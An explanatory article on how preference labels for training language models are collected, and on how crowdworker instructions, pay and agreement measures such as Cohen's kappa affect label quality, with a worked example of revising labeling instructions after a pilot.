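# Instructions and Quality Control for Crowdworkers Who Label Preference Data for Language Models

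## What preference labelers do and how their agreement is measured

Preference labelers are paid to compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. Developers use these marks to train the model toward answers that people like, since nobody can write a formula that separates good answers from poor ones. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It relies on the fact that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

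In each task, called a comparison, a worker reads one prompt and two responses to it, then chooses between the responses. The recorded choice is a preference label. A developer may buy tens of thousands of these labels from workers it never meets, so it has to decide how to instruct them and then find out whose labels it can trust.

### From the worker's screen to the trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the work in unusual detail. A worker typed a message into a chat window, such as a factual question or a request for help with a document, and two responses appeared. The worker chose the more helpful and honest one and indicated how strong the preference was. That response became part of the conversation, the worker wrote a follow-up, and two more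 responses appeared. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For a separate dataset, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful response.

Most of the detail in a worker's answer is lost before training. Some projects use a five-step scale with a tie in the middle. Bai and colleagues used eight steps with no tie, discarded comparisons in which the worker had marked the weakest preference, and reduced the rest to binary labels that had equal weight however strong the preference was. The label also records only which response the worker preferred, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong.

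The training team receives a list of prompts, each with two responses and a label. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard ways to use this data. In RLHF, the team first trains a reward model, a separate model that scores responses to prompts, and then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), updates the language model on the labeled pairs without a reward model.

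Either way, something has to connect scores to choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose A. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

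Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels more probable, with larger corrections for less expected labels. In the example, the correction is proportional to 0.27 if the worker picks A and 0.73 if the worker picks B. A careless mistake on an obvious comparison therefore changes the scores more than a correct label does. DPO uses the same formula but bases the score on how much more probable the language model now makes the response than it did at the start of this stage of training.

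When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on helpfulness data alone, its predicted percentages closely matched the workers' actual choices. Adding harmfulness data made the model slightly underconfident.

### Who the workers are

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the obvious place to find workers for most of the period in which researchers developed these methods. Kauffman, who once made a full-time living there, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that it opened in late 2005 as a marketplace where "requesters" posted small tasks, and that more than 500,000 workers signed up over its life. Tasks paid a few cents each, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Prolific, another open platform, supplies participants for academic studies.

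Bai and colleagues collected about 80% of their data on Mechanical Turk, from U.S. workers with the platform's "master" qualification. They also hired people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, where they could easily pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster, but hourly pay made it easier to get very high-quality conversations, presumably because hourly workers are paid for the time they spend reading to the end.

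Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Amazon's own labeling services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, lost access to its workers the same day. The only reason Amazon gave was a routine assessment of its services. By then, language models had become an alternative to open crowds for simple labeling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowdworkers and language models on texts from 14 research papers, measuring how well each agreed with other human coders. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.329 and the crowdworkers 0.199. Both figures are low, and the tasks involved sorting texts into categories, which is fairly different from choosing between two chatbot answers.

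Specialist vendors now handle much of the paid work. Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write and rate chatbot answers in the first years of ChatGPT. Newer firms recruit by profession. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates who grade model answers on contract. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $130 each per day. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Many of these workers have little choice of employer. They include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates facing a poor job market, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*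 (2026).

Better-paid labeling work can still be disorganized. The Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) follows a pseudonymous writer, Katya, through two Mercor projects. For the first, she wrote sample prompts, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal, but the client canceled the project within days. The second involved judging chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the online briefing was to start 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

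Katya's first project reflects a wider move from choosing the better response toward writing explicit grading criteria, though comparison work continues. The crowd-worker section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, lists "preference selection" among the jobs for which the company engages workers through data work platforms, according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas. The shares of current models' preference data that come from people and from other models are not public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

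A vendor also separates the developer from the workers. In the arrangement Lambert describes, the developer and vendor agree on written instructions, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones for poor quality.

### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest check on labels is the agreement rate, which is how often two people choose the same response when given the same comparisons. Bai and colleagues measured it on about 320 comparisons and described the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, about 63%, as poor.

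The number looks worse still beside the right baseline. Two people who flip coins will agree on half of all comparisons, so 63% is only 13 points above no information at all. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two people agree on 75% of comparisons and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With the same chance rate, Anthropic's 63% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.26.

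Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each option. If two workers each pick the left-hand response half the time, they agree by chance in 50% of cases (0.5 × 0.5 on the left and the same on the right). If both pick the left 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 82%, and an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels, yet kappa was 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct", which made chance agreement almost as high. Comparisons mostly avoid this problem when the developer shuffles which response appears on which side, because workers then choose each side about half the time unless they favor one regardless of content.

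Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labelers. For larger groups, researchers often report Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which also correct for chance agreement and use the same scale.

### Careful judgment or a coin flip

Low agreement prompts the suspicion that some workers are not really reading. Liu and colleagues turn the suspicion into a model with a single number for each worker, the effort rate η. With probability η the worker judges a comparison carefully. Otherwise the worker flips a coin. Let p be the share of people who would prefer response A after careful thought. The chance that this worker's label favors A is then

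$$P(\text{label is } A) = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

If 90% of careful readers prefer A in a comparison, a worker with an effort rate of 1 chooses A 90% of the time, one with a rate of 0.8 chooses it 82% of the time, and one who never reads chooses it 50% of the time. If careful readers are evenly split, all three workers choose A half the time, so their labels do not distinguish them. Close comparisons are common. Liu and colleagues estimated p for four preference datasets and found that most comparisons in three of them were vague.

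The model is deliberately crude. It assigns a worker the same effort rate for a two-line joke and a thousand words about tax law, though people presumably skim the second more. It also can't represent a worker who reads nothing and always picks the longer response, since that choice isn't random. But it does separate effort from taste and isolate the quantity a developer would most like to know.

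### Why there is often no right answer

Liu and colleagues hold that a comparison between responses typically has no "true label", because workers may legitimately prefer different things. For example, when asked how to fix a dripping tap, a model might give three short steps or a detailed page with warnings about old pipes, and sensible people will disagree about which is better. Preference labels can therefore rarely be checked in the way that image labels can, where anyone who looks at a photograph of a cat can confirm that the label "dog" is wrong.

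Some features of a response can be checked, such as whether a web address works, but Bai and colleagues found that their workers often preferred responses with dead links, despite a reminder that "lying isn't helpful". Agreement between workers depends a good deal on how much of the judgment can be checked this way. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people followed a protocol that defined four axes of comparison, and kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. By contrast, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. They agreed on 56.0% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance, even though all of them had passed two attention checks, which test only whether a person is reading.

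Expert labelers also disagree. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. For each query the researchers kept only the two best reports, so few choices were easy. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.412, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Across topics, kappa ranged from 0.348 in the arts to 0.503 in law and regulation.

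Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% as a practical ceiling on how well any model could predict such labels. That ceiling seems too low, because a majority verdict is easier to predict than one person's choice. In the persuasion experiment, a language model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while individuals matched each other only 56.0% of the time.

The same agreement rate can also have different causes. Under the effort model, agreement would be 71.4% if every expert read every report carefully and informed opinion split about 83 to 17 on each pair. It would be the same if informed opinion were unanimous on every pair but each expert judged only 65% of the pairs carefully and guessed on the rest.

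## How many workers read the instructions

A worker can judge every comparison carefully and still apply the wrong standard. If the instructions rank accuracy above friendliness, a worker who skipped that line may study both responses closely and keep choosing the friendlier one. The effort model would give this worker a rate of 1, even though the labels would not follow the developer's standard. How often this happens depends first on how many workers read their instructions, and the most direct measurement of that dates from 2015.

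### A geography quiz with a hidden answer

Rothwell, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Job Complexity and User Attention in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, posted a fake job, presented as a ten-question geography quiz, on a crowdsourcing platform. The second paragraph of the instructions said that the job was an experiment and gave a secret answer to enter for every question. Workers who skipped the instructions or stopped after the first paragraph answered it as a real quiz and failed.

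The researchers offered the job to two groups. The vetted workers had answered at least 100 test questions in earlier jobs with at least 70% accuracy. The unvetted group was open to anyone and consisted mostly of newcomers and people with poor records. The researchers then ran two easier versions, each with workers who had not seen the trick before. One opened with a conspicuous warning that workers would fail unless they read on, and the other gave the answer in the job's title.

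| Where the answer appeared | Unvetted workers who passed | Vetted workers who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Second paragraph of the instructions | 129 of 509 (25%) | 80 of 297 (27%) |
| Instructions with a prominent warning | 159 of 339 (47%) | 121 of 292 (41%) |
| Title of the job | 187 of 328 (57%) | 114 of 143 (80%) |

In the first two versions, chance could easily explain the difference between the groups (p = 0.62 and p = 0.17). Vetted workers clearly did better only when the answer was in the title. A record of accurate work therefore barely predicted who would read the instructions. One explanation the researchers offer is that experienced workers feel confident enough to start at once and expect to learn the job from its test questions. Workers who failed saw a message that the answers were in the instructions. About 1% of workers disputed their result, and nothing they wrote suggested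 that they had gone back to the instructions.

Even with the answer in the title, 43% of unvetted workers failed, so some workers would have failed wherever the answer appeared. Some may have been automated programs, and others may have been unwilling to give the same odd answer to ten geography questions. The figures therefore do not mean that three-quarters of workers read nothing. Dividing the pass rate for the hidden answer by the pass rate for the title roughly corrects for this, and gives 44% for unvetted workers and 34% for vetted ones. By this estimate, more than half of the workers who would have passed with the answer in the title missed it in the second paragraph.

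People think they already know how to take a geography quiz, so the quiz may overstate how often workers skip instructions in general. But it is a fairly good stand-in for preference labeling, because choosing the better of two answers also seems to need no explanation.

In a second experiment, Rothwell and colleagues kept the instructions the same and changed the interface. Workers had to mark the channels, genres, people and programs mentioned in sentences about media. One version had a separate box for each category, with rules and examples that popped up beside it. In the other, workers retyped the sentence with tags around each name, and had to scroll back to the top of the page to check a rule. The entry quiz stopped 11.1% of workers in the version with boxes and 45.5% in the version with tags. Those who got through were about equally accurate, at 92% and 89%, but the job took 143 minutes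 with boxes and 228 with tags.

The exact percentages mean little because only 16 workers saw one version and 10 saw the other. The pop-ups also changed where the rules appeared, so the experiment did not separate the effect of a simpler layout from that of making the rules easy to consult. Rothwell and colleagues concluded that designers should not rely on workers reading directions, and that test questions teach better. The sham quiz supports the first claim, but neither experiment tested whether questions taught better than instructions, so the second is closer to professional advice than to a finding.

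### The price of reading

A worker paid per comparison earns nothing while reading instructions. At 240 words a minute, a 3,000-word guide takes 12.5 minutes to read. If the worker's time is worth $12 an hour, that reading costs $2.50, or the pay for about a dozen one-minute comparisons at 20 cents each. The $12 rate is realistic. It was the median minimum rate that Mechanical Turk workers said they would accept in a survey reported in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023).

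Whether the cost matters depends on how much work follows. For a worker who completes n comparisons at this pace, hourly earnings including the reading time are

$$12 \times \frac{n}{n + 12.5}$$

A worker who does 10 comparisons and leaves earns $5.33 an hour, one who does 100 earns $10.67, and one who does 1,000 earns $11.85. On an open platform, workers often cannot know in advance how many comparisons they will get to do, because other people may take the remaining tasks first.

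The worker also has to gain something from reading. If reading raises the probability that the developer accepts and pays for each label by d, the worker gains 0.20 × n × d dollars over n comparisons. This exceeds $2.50 only if n × d is greater than 12.5. With an increase of five percentage points, the worker needs more than 250 comparisons to come out ahead. If the developer pays for every label regardless, the worker gains no money by reading.

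This arithmetic leaves out some reasons to read the instructions. Many people want to do a job properly, and a rejection can cost a worker more than one payment because requesters often exclude workers with lower approval rates. But the arithmetic also assumes that the instructions are worth reading. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites an earlier review of 56 Mechanical Turk tasks, in which 28% had incomplete, unrelated or ambiguous instructions. A worker who has met many such tasks may reasonably prefer trial and error. Long instructions can also deter people from accepting a task.

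### Workers who do read closely

The evidence on crowdworkers is not all discouraging, and much of it comes from a test for psychology surveys introduced in *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009). The test looks like an ordinary question, such as which sports a person plays, but the text above it tells the reader to ignore the list of sports and do something else, such as click on the title. People who tick a sport show that they did not read the text.

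Of 213 people at New York University, 46% failed the check. In an earlier question, participants had named the most they would pay for a can of soda from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. Those who passed the check offered an average of $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Among those who failed, the offers did not reliably differ, apparently because many of them had also missed where the soda came from.

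Oppenheimer and colleagues then tested whether such people could not follow instructions or simply had not read them. A new group of 144 took the check first, and the 50 who failed had to repeat it until they passed. Most needed only one more attempt. Those 50 then offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else. Supervision also helped. In a paper version of the check, 28.7% of students with little interest in psychology failed when unsupervised, compared with 14.0% of similar students with a supervisor present. Failure to read thus depends partly on the setting, which the people running a labeling project can change.

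Mechanical Turk workers have done well on these checks. In three online surveys from 2013 and 2014, researchers compared workers who had at least 100 approved tasks and a 95% approval rating with students at a large Midwestern university. On a version of the check already in wide use, 95% of 396 workers passed, compared with 39% of 85 students. On a newly written version, 96% of workers and 26% of students passed.

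The third survey put the crucial sentence at the end of a three-sentence introduction to some routine questions about the respondent. This time 25.5% of 149 workers and 2.2% of 90 students passed. The workers still did far better than the students, but their pass rate was almost identical to that of the workers in the sham geography quiz. The first two checks each had a large block of text and a box for typing a phrase. Some requesters had made payment depend on passing checks like these, so experienced workers had good reason to learn to recognize them.

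Recognizing checks cannot be the whole explanation, because the workers also reacted more strongly than the students to the difference between the resort and the grocery store, in a question that did not resemble a check. The surveys are good evidence that experienced crowdworkers read more carefully than students, but much weaker evidence that most workers read instructions without being warned to.

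Later comparisons show that the answer depends on the check and the pool of workers. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) asked people to recall a color mentioned in the consent form. On Mechanical Turk, 76% could, while 98% correctly answered "what is 3 x 4?", so the easier check would have made the group look much more attentive. On Prolific, 99% remembered the color, compared with 96% of a group recruited through CloudResearch, a service that screens Mechanical Turk workers. Screening therefore closed most of the gap between Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

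By February 2024, the familiar checks had become poor at identifying inattentive workers on Mechanical Turk. Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025), in *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, combined three of them with an infrequency scale, a set of 11 statements that look like part of an ordinary personality questionnaire but that nearly all attentive people answer the same way. Of 429 Mechanical Turk respondents, 95% scored as inattentive, and 77% did so despite passing at least two of the three familiar checks. On Prolific, only 3% scored as inattentive. The researchers had not restricted the sample to workers with good records, which probably made the Mechanical Turk result worse.

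### What workers say they want

Workers in the survey by Huang and colleagues asked for instructions with more detail and more examples, rather than shorter ones. One complained that requesters offer only "super basic, obvious examples". For confusing tasks such as subjective ratings, 69.1% wanted to know the purpose of the question and 50.0% wanted more context. When respondents ranked what makes a requester seem reasonable and reliable, clear instructions came second, after pay.

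The survey probably overrepresents careful workers. It received 207 responses, and the researchers discarded 59 as spam or incomplete, partly based on the written answers. People who skip instructions are also likely to skip questions about them, or to answer so badly that researchers discard their responses.

Still, workers can want detailed instructions and also skip a long introduction. A worker may ignore the guide at first, when every comparison looks easy, but want it later, when one response is more accurate and the other is more complete. The requests for better examples are consistent with this, since workers do not need help with obvious cases.

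Forcing people to spend time on a page is unlikely to produce the same interest. In one survey, 41.5% of respondents said they spend the extra time on other things when a task sets a minimum response time. A timer on the instructions would show that the page was open but not whether the worker read it.

### Recent evidence from people who label model outputs

Newer studies examine tasks closer to preference labeling, but they mostly measure something other than whether workers read the instructions. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked what 300 Prolific workers read as they compared responses from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. The text stayed blurred until a worker moved the mouse over it. Workers paused on about 59% of the words in the prompts and 55% of those in the responses. Even careful readers pass quickly over words such as "the".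 But the skipped words clustered toward the ends of responses, especially rejected ones, which suggests that many workers decided partway through.

Skimming did not seem to make the labels less consistent. Pairs of workers who agreed had covered 58% of the words on average, compared with 57% for pairs who disagreed. A worker can often see that a response is bad without finishing it. Skimming instructions would be riskier, because a rule on the last page may reverse what the first page seems to imply. The workers had completed a tutorial with instructions, two examples and two practice items, but de Langis and colleagues did not report how much of the instructions the workers read.

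*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people from a Prolific pool with experience in evaluating and testing models, and excluded only four for failing attention checks. This is an encouraging sign that people in this selected group were paying basic attention. But the checks were simple questions unrelated to the task, so a person could pass them without understanding the task's instructions. Benchmark comparisons come closer to testing whether workers understood them.

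Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested understanding in a project where Prolific workers labeled excerpts from community conversations according to a list of themes. They mixed two questions with widely agreed answers into each worker's 20 excerpts, and the failure rate was 11.6%. In the main dataset, they had picked questions on which 13 or 14 out of 15 earlier workers agreed, so between 7% and 13% of that earlier group would also have failed. The result is about what one would expect if the later workers understood the task as well as the earlier ones did, so it doesn't show that about one worker in nine skipped the instructions.

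Language models have made it harder to tell whether workers read the instructions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific and looked for signs that a language model had helped with the answers. They flagged 83.7% of 49 participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% of 50 on Prolific. According to the review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, autonomous AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. A chatbot can find an answer hidden deep in the instructions, so a test that once separated readers from skimmers may now also pass people who read nothing and gave the page to a chatbot.

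### From microtasks to hourly contracts

The incentive to read the guide changes most for contractors. A contractor who is paid by the hour from the moment they open the guide loses no pay by reading it, and one who expects to label for six weeks has far more use for it than someone who will do ten comparisons. Both facts should make reading more common than it was in 2015.

Hourly pay does not always cover the reading, though. A former AI trainer writing in The Spinoff describes hours of unpaid training for new projects, and being too exhausted one night even to read the instructions. Job advertisements for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, warn that "lower rates may apply" during onboarding, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. One worker in Portugal put the real rate at about $4 an hour after counting all unpaid work. For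 people in this position, reading the guide takes unpaid time, much as it does for microtask workers, and the guide may be much longer.

Time limits can have a similar effect on workers whose hours are fully paid. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian report about a woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini models for the contracting firm GlobalLogic. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, and her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. Rereading a 3,000-word guide would take 12.5 of those 15 minutes, so even a conscientious rater would have to work from memory.

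The percentages from the sham quiz are not a reliable estimate for contractors, who differ from that crowd in pay, selection and length of service, but two of its other results probably apply to them. Many more people noticed prominent text than text in the second paragraph, and this seems to depend more on how people scan a page than on how they are paid. Accuracy on past work was also a poor guide to who reads instructions. Some vendors select contractors by degree or profession, which has even less to do with reading instructions, and an experienced lawyer may feel especially sure of knowing what makes a legal answer good without reading them.

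No one seems to have published an equivalent of the sham quiz for contracted preference labelers. A developer could run one cheaply by placing a harmless request deep in its guidelines and counting how many people comply. Common practice gives developers little chance to learn whether labelers read the instructions. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), describes the usual training as a PDF of instructions with no questions or feedback, after which labeling begins immediately and quality checks wait until the data is in.

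## Writing instructions for comparing two responses

Some workers on a comparison job read only the most prominent instructions and do ten comparisons, while others stay for weeks and want an answer to every hard case. A sensible way to serve both is to put the few rules that decide most comparisons on the labeling screen and keep the rest in a document that workers can consult. Choosing the on-screen rules takes longer than writing them.

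### From one question to a tested draft

The writer first chooses one question for the worker to answer. "Which response is better?" is too open, because a response can be better for one person and worse for another. Bai and colleagues had workers ask themselves whether a response was a thoughtful, honest attempt to help them, which made sense because the workers had written the prompts. When the prompts come from strangers, the question has to say whose point of view the worker should judge from. In *WebGPT* (2021), a project in which OpenAI trained a model to answer questions using web pages, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues once asked which answer would be more helpful to the person who had posed the question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, workers settled borderline cases by considering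 which output they themselves would rather receive from a customer assistant. The two questions can lead to different choices. A nurse might prefer a one-line answer about ibuprofen for herself but think a stranger would be better helped by an answer that includes the maximum dose.

The instructions should then rank the criteria. Nakano and colleagues told workers to use their judgment but to give the most weight to unsupported information, and then to whether the answer addressed the core question. Additional helpful information came next, followed by coherence and citation errors. Irrelevant material came last, though it could count for more in extreme cases.

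An unranked list of criteria gives workers no way to decide when two criteria conflict, and numerical weights don't help much. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) asked Mechanical Turk workers to weigh helpfulness against verbosity using the vector (0.7071, 0.7071). This gives the two criteria equal weight, but it doesn't establish how many surplus sentences equal one missing fact. The job paid $0.01 per comparison, which covers three seconds of work at $12 an hour.

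Workers should also be able to judge each criterion from what is on the screen. The InstructGPT researchers at first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the output, so they switched to narrower questions, such as whether it denigrated a protected class. Nakano and colleagues asked whether a claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. Asking whether it was true would have required each worker to do independent research.

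A strict ranking of criteria fails when a tiny difference on the top criterion outweighs a huge difference on the next one, so the writer also has to explain how to resolve the most common conflicts. For example, the InstructGPT instructions normally required workers to favor the more truthful and harmless output over the more helpful one. Workers made an exception if one output was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice.

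Two or three examples can then show how the rules apply, as long as the choice is not obvious. Bai and colleagues linked to a page of worked examples, including one about a cat owner who had just got a dog. One sample response asked for details about the pets that the assistant did not need, another cited an invented statistic, and a third claimed to have consulted the assistant's son. All of them were fluent and friendly, and a note beside each explained what was right or wrong with it. Such examples are useful because a worker in a hurry might well have rewarded the bad responses.

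Each rule should be beside the control it governs. If workers may declare a tie, the rule for ties should appear next to the tie button, and a definition of "serious error" should be visible where the worker makes the choice. The reading experiments suggest that many workers will never see a definition placed in the second paragraph of an introduction. Bai and colleagues showed their basic instructions in a pop-up window when a worker first loaded the task, and kept them available throughout.

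The draft then needs a pilot, in which perhaps a dozen workers label the same few dozen comparisons and give reasons. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required workers to justify every choice in one or two sentences. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that workers record which guideline they relied on for each item. Either record helps the developer tell whether two workers who disagree applied different rules or read the same rule differently. It is also worth asking workers what shortcuts they have found, as Nakano and colleagues did when they surveyed their contractors.

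A language model can cheaply test draft instructions before human workers use them. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compared models given only a minimal task description with models also given the original guidelines for human workers. The guidelines substantially improved performance for every model and dataset. The researchers also tried revising guidelines based on discrepancies in the labels, as a developer would after a human pilot. Such a test may expose ambiguous rules, but it will not expose rules that people overlook, because a model processes every line it receives.

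### An illustration, before and after a pilot

Here is an invented instruction of about 100 words for judging general questions put to a chatbot:

The instructions can ask labelers which response would be more useful to the person who wrote the prompt. Labelers should first reject any response with a serious factual error. If both pass, they should choose the one that covers more of what the person asked for, and if the two are still tied, the one that is easier to follow. They should not favor a response because it is longer or friendlier. For example, if the prompt asks how long to hard-boil an egg, and Response A says ten minutes while Response B says an hour and adds three serving ideas, labelers should choose A because B is wrong about the one thing the person asked.

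Suppose 12 workers use these instructions to label the same 40 comparisons, and at least three workers disagree with the majority on 14 of them. The workers' reasons show that in six of the 14, they disagreed over whether a small mistake in the more complete response was "serious". In four, both responses had serious errors, so the first rule eliminated both and workers made up their own way to choose. In the last four, workers understood the rules but preferred different styles. The egg example didn't help anyone, since all 12 would have chosen A without it.

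The developer can fix the first two problems by defining "serious" and adding a rule for two bad responses. A closer example can replace the egg:

> Choose the response that would be more useful to the person who wrote the prompt. If only one response has a serious error, choose the other. An error is serious if it spoils the answer to the main question or could cause harm. If both responses have a serious error, choose the less damaging one. If neither does, ignore small slips and choose the response that covers more of what the person asked for. If they are still tied, choose the one you find easier to follow. Do not favor a response because it is longer or friendlier. For example, suppose the prompt asks for an outline of Marie Curie's career. Response A covers both her Nobel Prizes but dates the first a year late, while Response B makes no mistakes but omits the second prize. Choose A.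 If the prompt asks only for the year of her first prize, choose B.

The revision doesn't try to settle disagreements about style, because a rule could remove them only by replacing the workers' tastes with the developer's. The next pilot should use new workers, because the first 12 have already decided for themselves how to handle the hard cases.

### What a longer instruction cost on Mechanical Turk

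The revised version is about 40 words longer, and extra words may put workers off. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, tested this along with other common advice for Mechanical Turk requesters. They wrote eight versions of one job to test seven recommendations, such as using bullet points and giving examples. The job asked workers to extract information from a picture and supply shortened web addresses. The control version broke all seven recommendations, and each of the others followed only one. Fifteen workers did each version, 120 in all, for $0.75 each.

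The version that explained which errors would lead to rejection was the only one that clearly changed how many workers accepted the job after previewing it. Its acceptance rate was 45 percentage points below the control's, and the smallest gap the test could distinguish from chance was 28 points. This version had 199 words, compared with 89 in the control and an average of about 91 in the other versions.

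Wu and Quinn concluded that requesters who want quick results should keep tasks short. That is plausible, but the longest version, at 199 words, was also the one that spelled out how workers could lose their pay, and some may have left for that reason. Separating the effect of length from the effect of the warning would take another version of the same length with more reassuring content.

The paper's advice to name the necessary tools and give concrete examples is stronger than its accuracy results support. No version differed reliably from the control. The version that named the tools came closest, with a gap of 30 points against a threshold of 32, and the version with examples had a gap of 20. When Wu and Quinn compared all the versions with one another, they found three reliable differences. Naming tools beat explaining rejections by 40 points, and it beat the version whose only good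 feature was that each question could be answered independently of the others by 50. Giving examples beat that same version by 40.

The version with independent questions seems to have been about 20 points less accurate than the control, so part of its gap with the other versions reflects its own poor result. The 40-point gap between naming tools and explaining rejections doesn't fit the other figures, because those two versions differed from the control by 30 points and about 3 points. They could be at most about 33 points apart, which is below this test's threshold of 37. With 15 workers per version, one careless worker can shift a version's accuracy by almost seven points.

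The researchers explained the better results by noting that many workers had failed to shorten the web address, a mistake that both the named tool and the example addressed. This explanation still suggests that extra words in instructions help most where workers make mistakes. In preference labeling, that will often be where criteria conflict.

### The case for longer guidance

Nakano and colleagues gave their contractors a video and a detailed document, and designed a seven-step procedure for each comparison. A worker first checked that the question made sense, then read one answer with its references and rated how trustworthy those references were. The worker then marked each claim in the answer for its support and relevance. After doing the same for the other answer, the worker compared the two on several criteria and gave an overall rating. A comparison took about ten minutes on average.

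Only the final rating was used in training. The researchers tried using some of the other information, but it did not significantly improve the reward model's accuracy. For most of the project, they required workers to complete every step in only a tenth of comparisons. In the rest, only the final rating was required. If the intermediate steps were worth the time, it was probably because they made workers look at the evidence before choosing.

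Researchers and workers agreed on 74% of these comparisons, and workers agreed with one another on 73%. A comparison counted as half an agreement when one person declared a tie and the other did not. The workers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They had detailed written instructions for each task, some initial training and a chat room where researchers answered questions.

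Bai and colleagues deliberately defined much less. They largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and "the wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more intensively checked dataset.

Anthropic's agreement rate was only 63%, about ten points below InstructGPT's, but the projects differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to detailed guidance. Anthropic's workers wrote their own conversations, and the researchers noticed that more sophisticated conversations led to harder choices. The companies also selected workers differently. Selection may not have had the expected effect, since a second InstructGPT group that had not taken the screening test reached 77.3% agreement, higher than the group that had.

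Anthropic's instructions were more detailed than its minimal definitions. Besides the pop-up and the page of examples, about 30 regular workers had a Slack channel where researchers discussed difficult cases as they arose. The examples page also contained firm rules, including a warning never to reward the model for saying something false. Workers thus received much guidance about particular mistakes but little about how to weigh one virtue against another.

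Nakano and colleagues used a much shorter version when they compared their model's answers with popular answers from Reddit. They worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary users want, so they hired new contractors who had never seen the long document. These contractors compared the answers for accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. Their core instructions were under 100 words long, and a few hundred more words covered questions such as what to do if only one answer appeared. The researchers still considered their evaluations with the full instructions more meaningful, partly because short instructions make it harder to know which criteria people are using.

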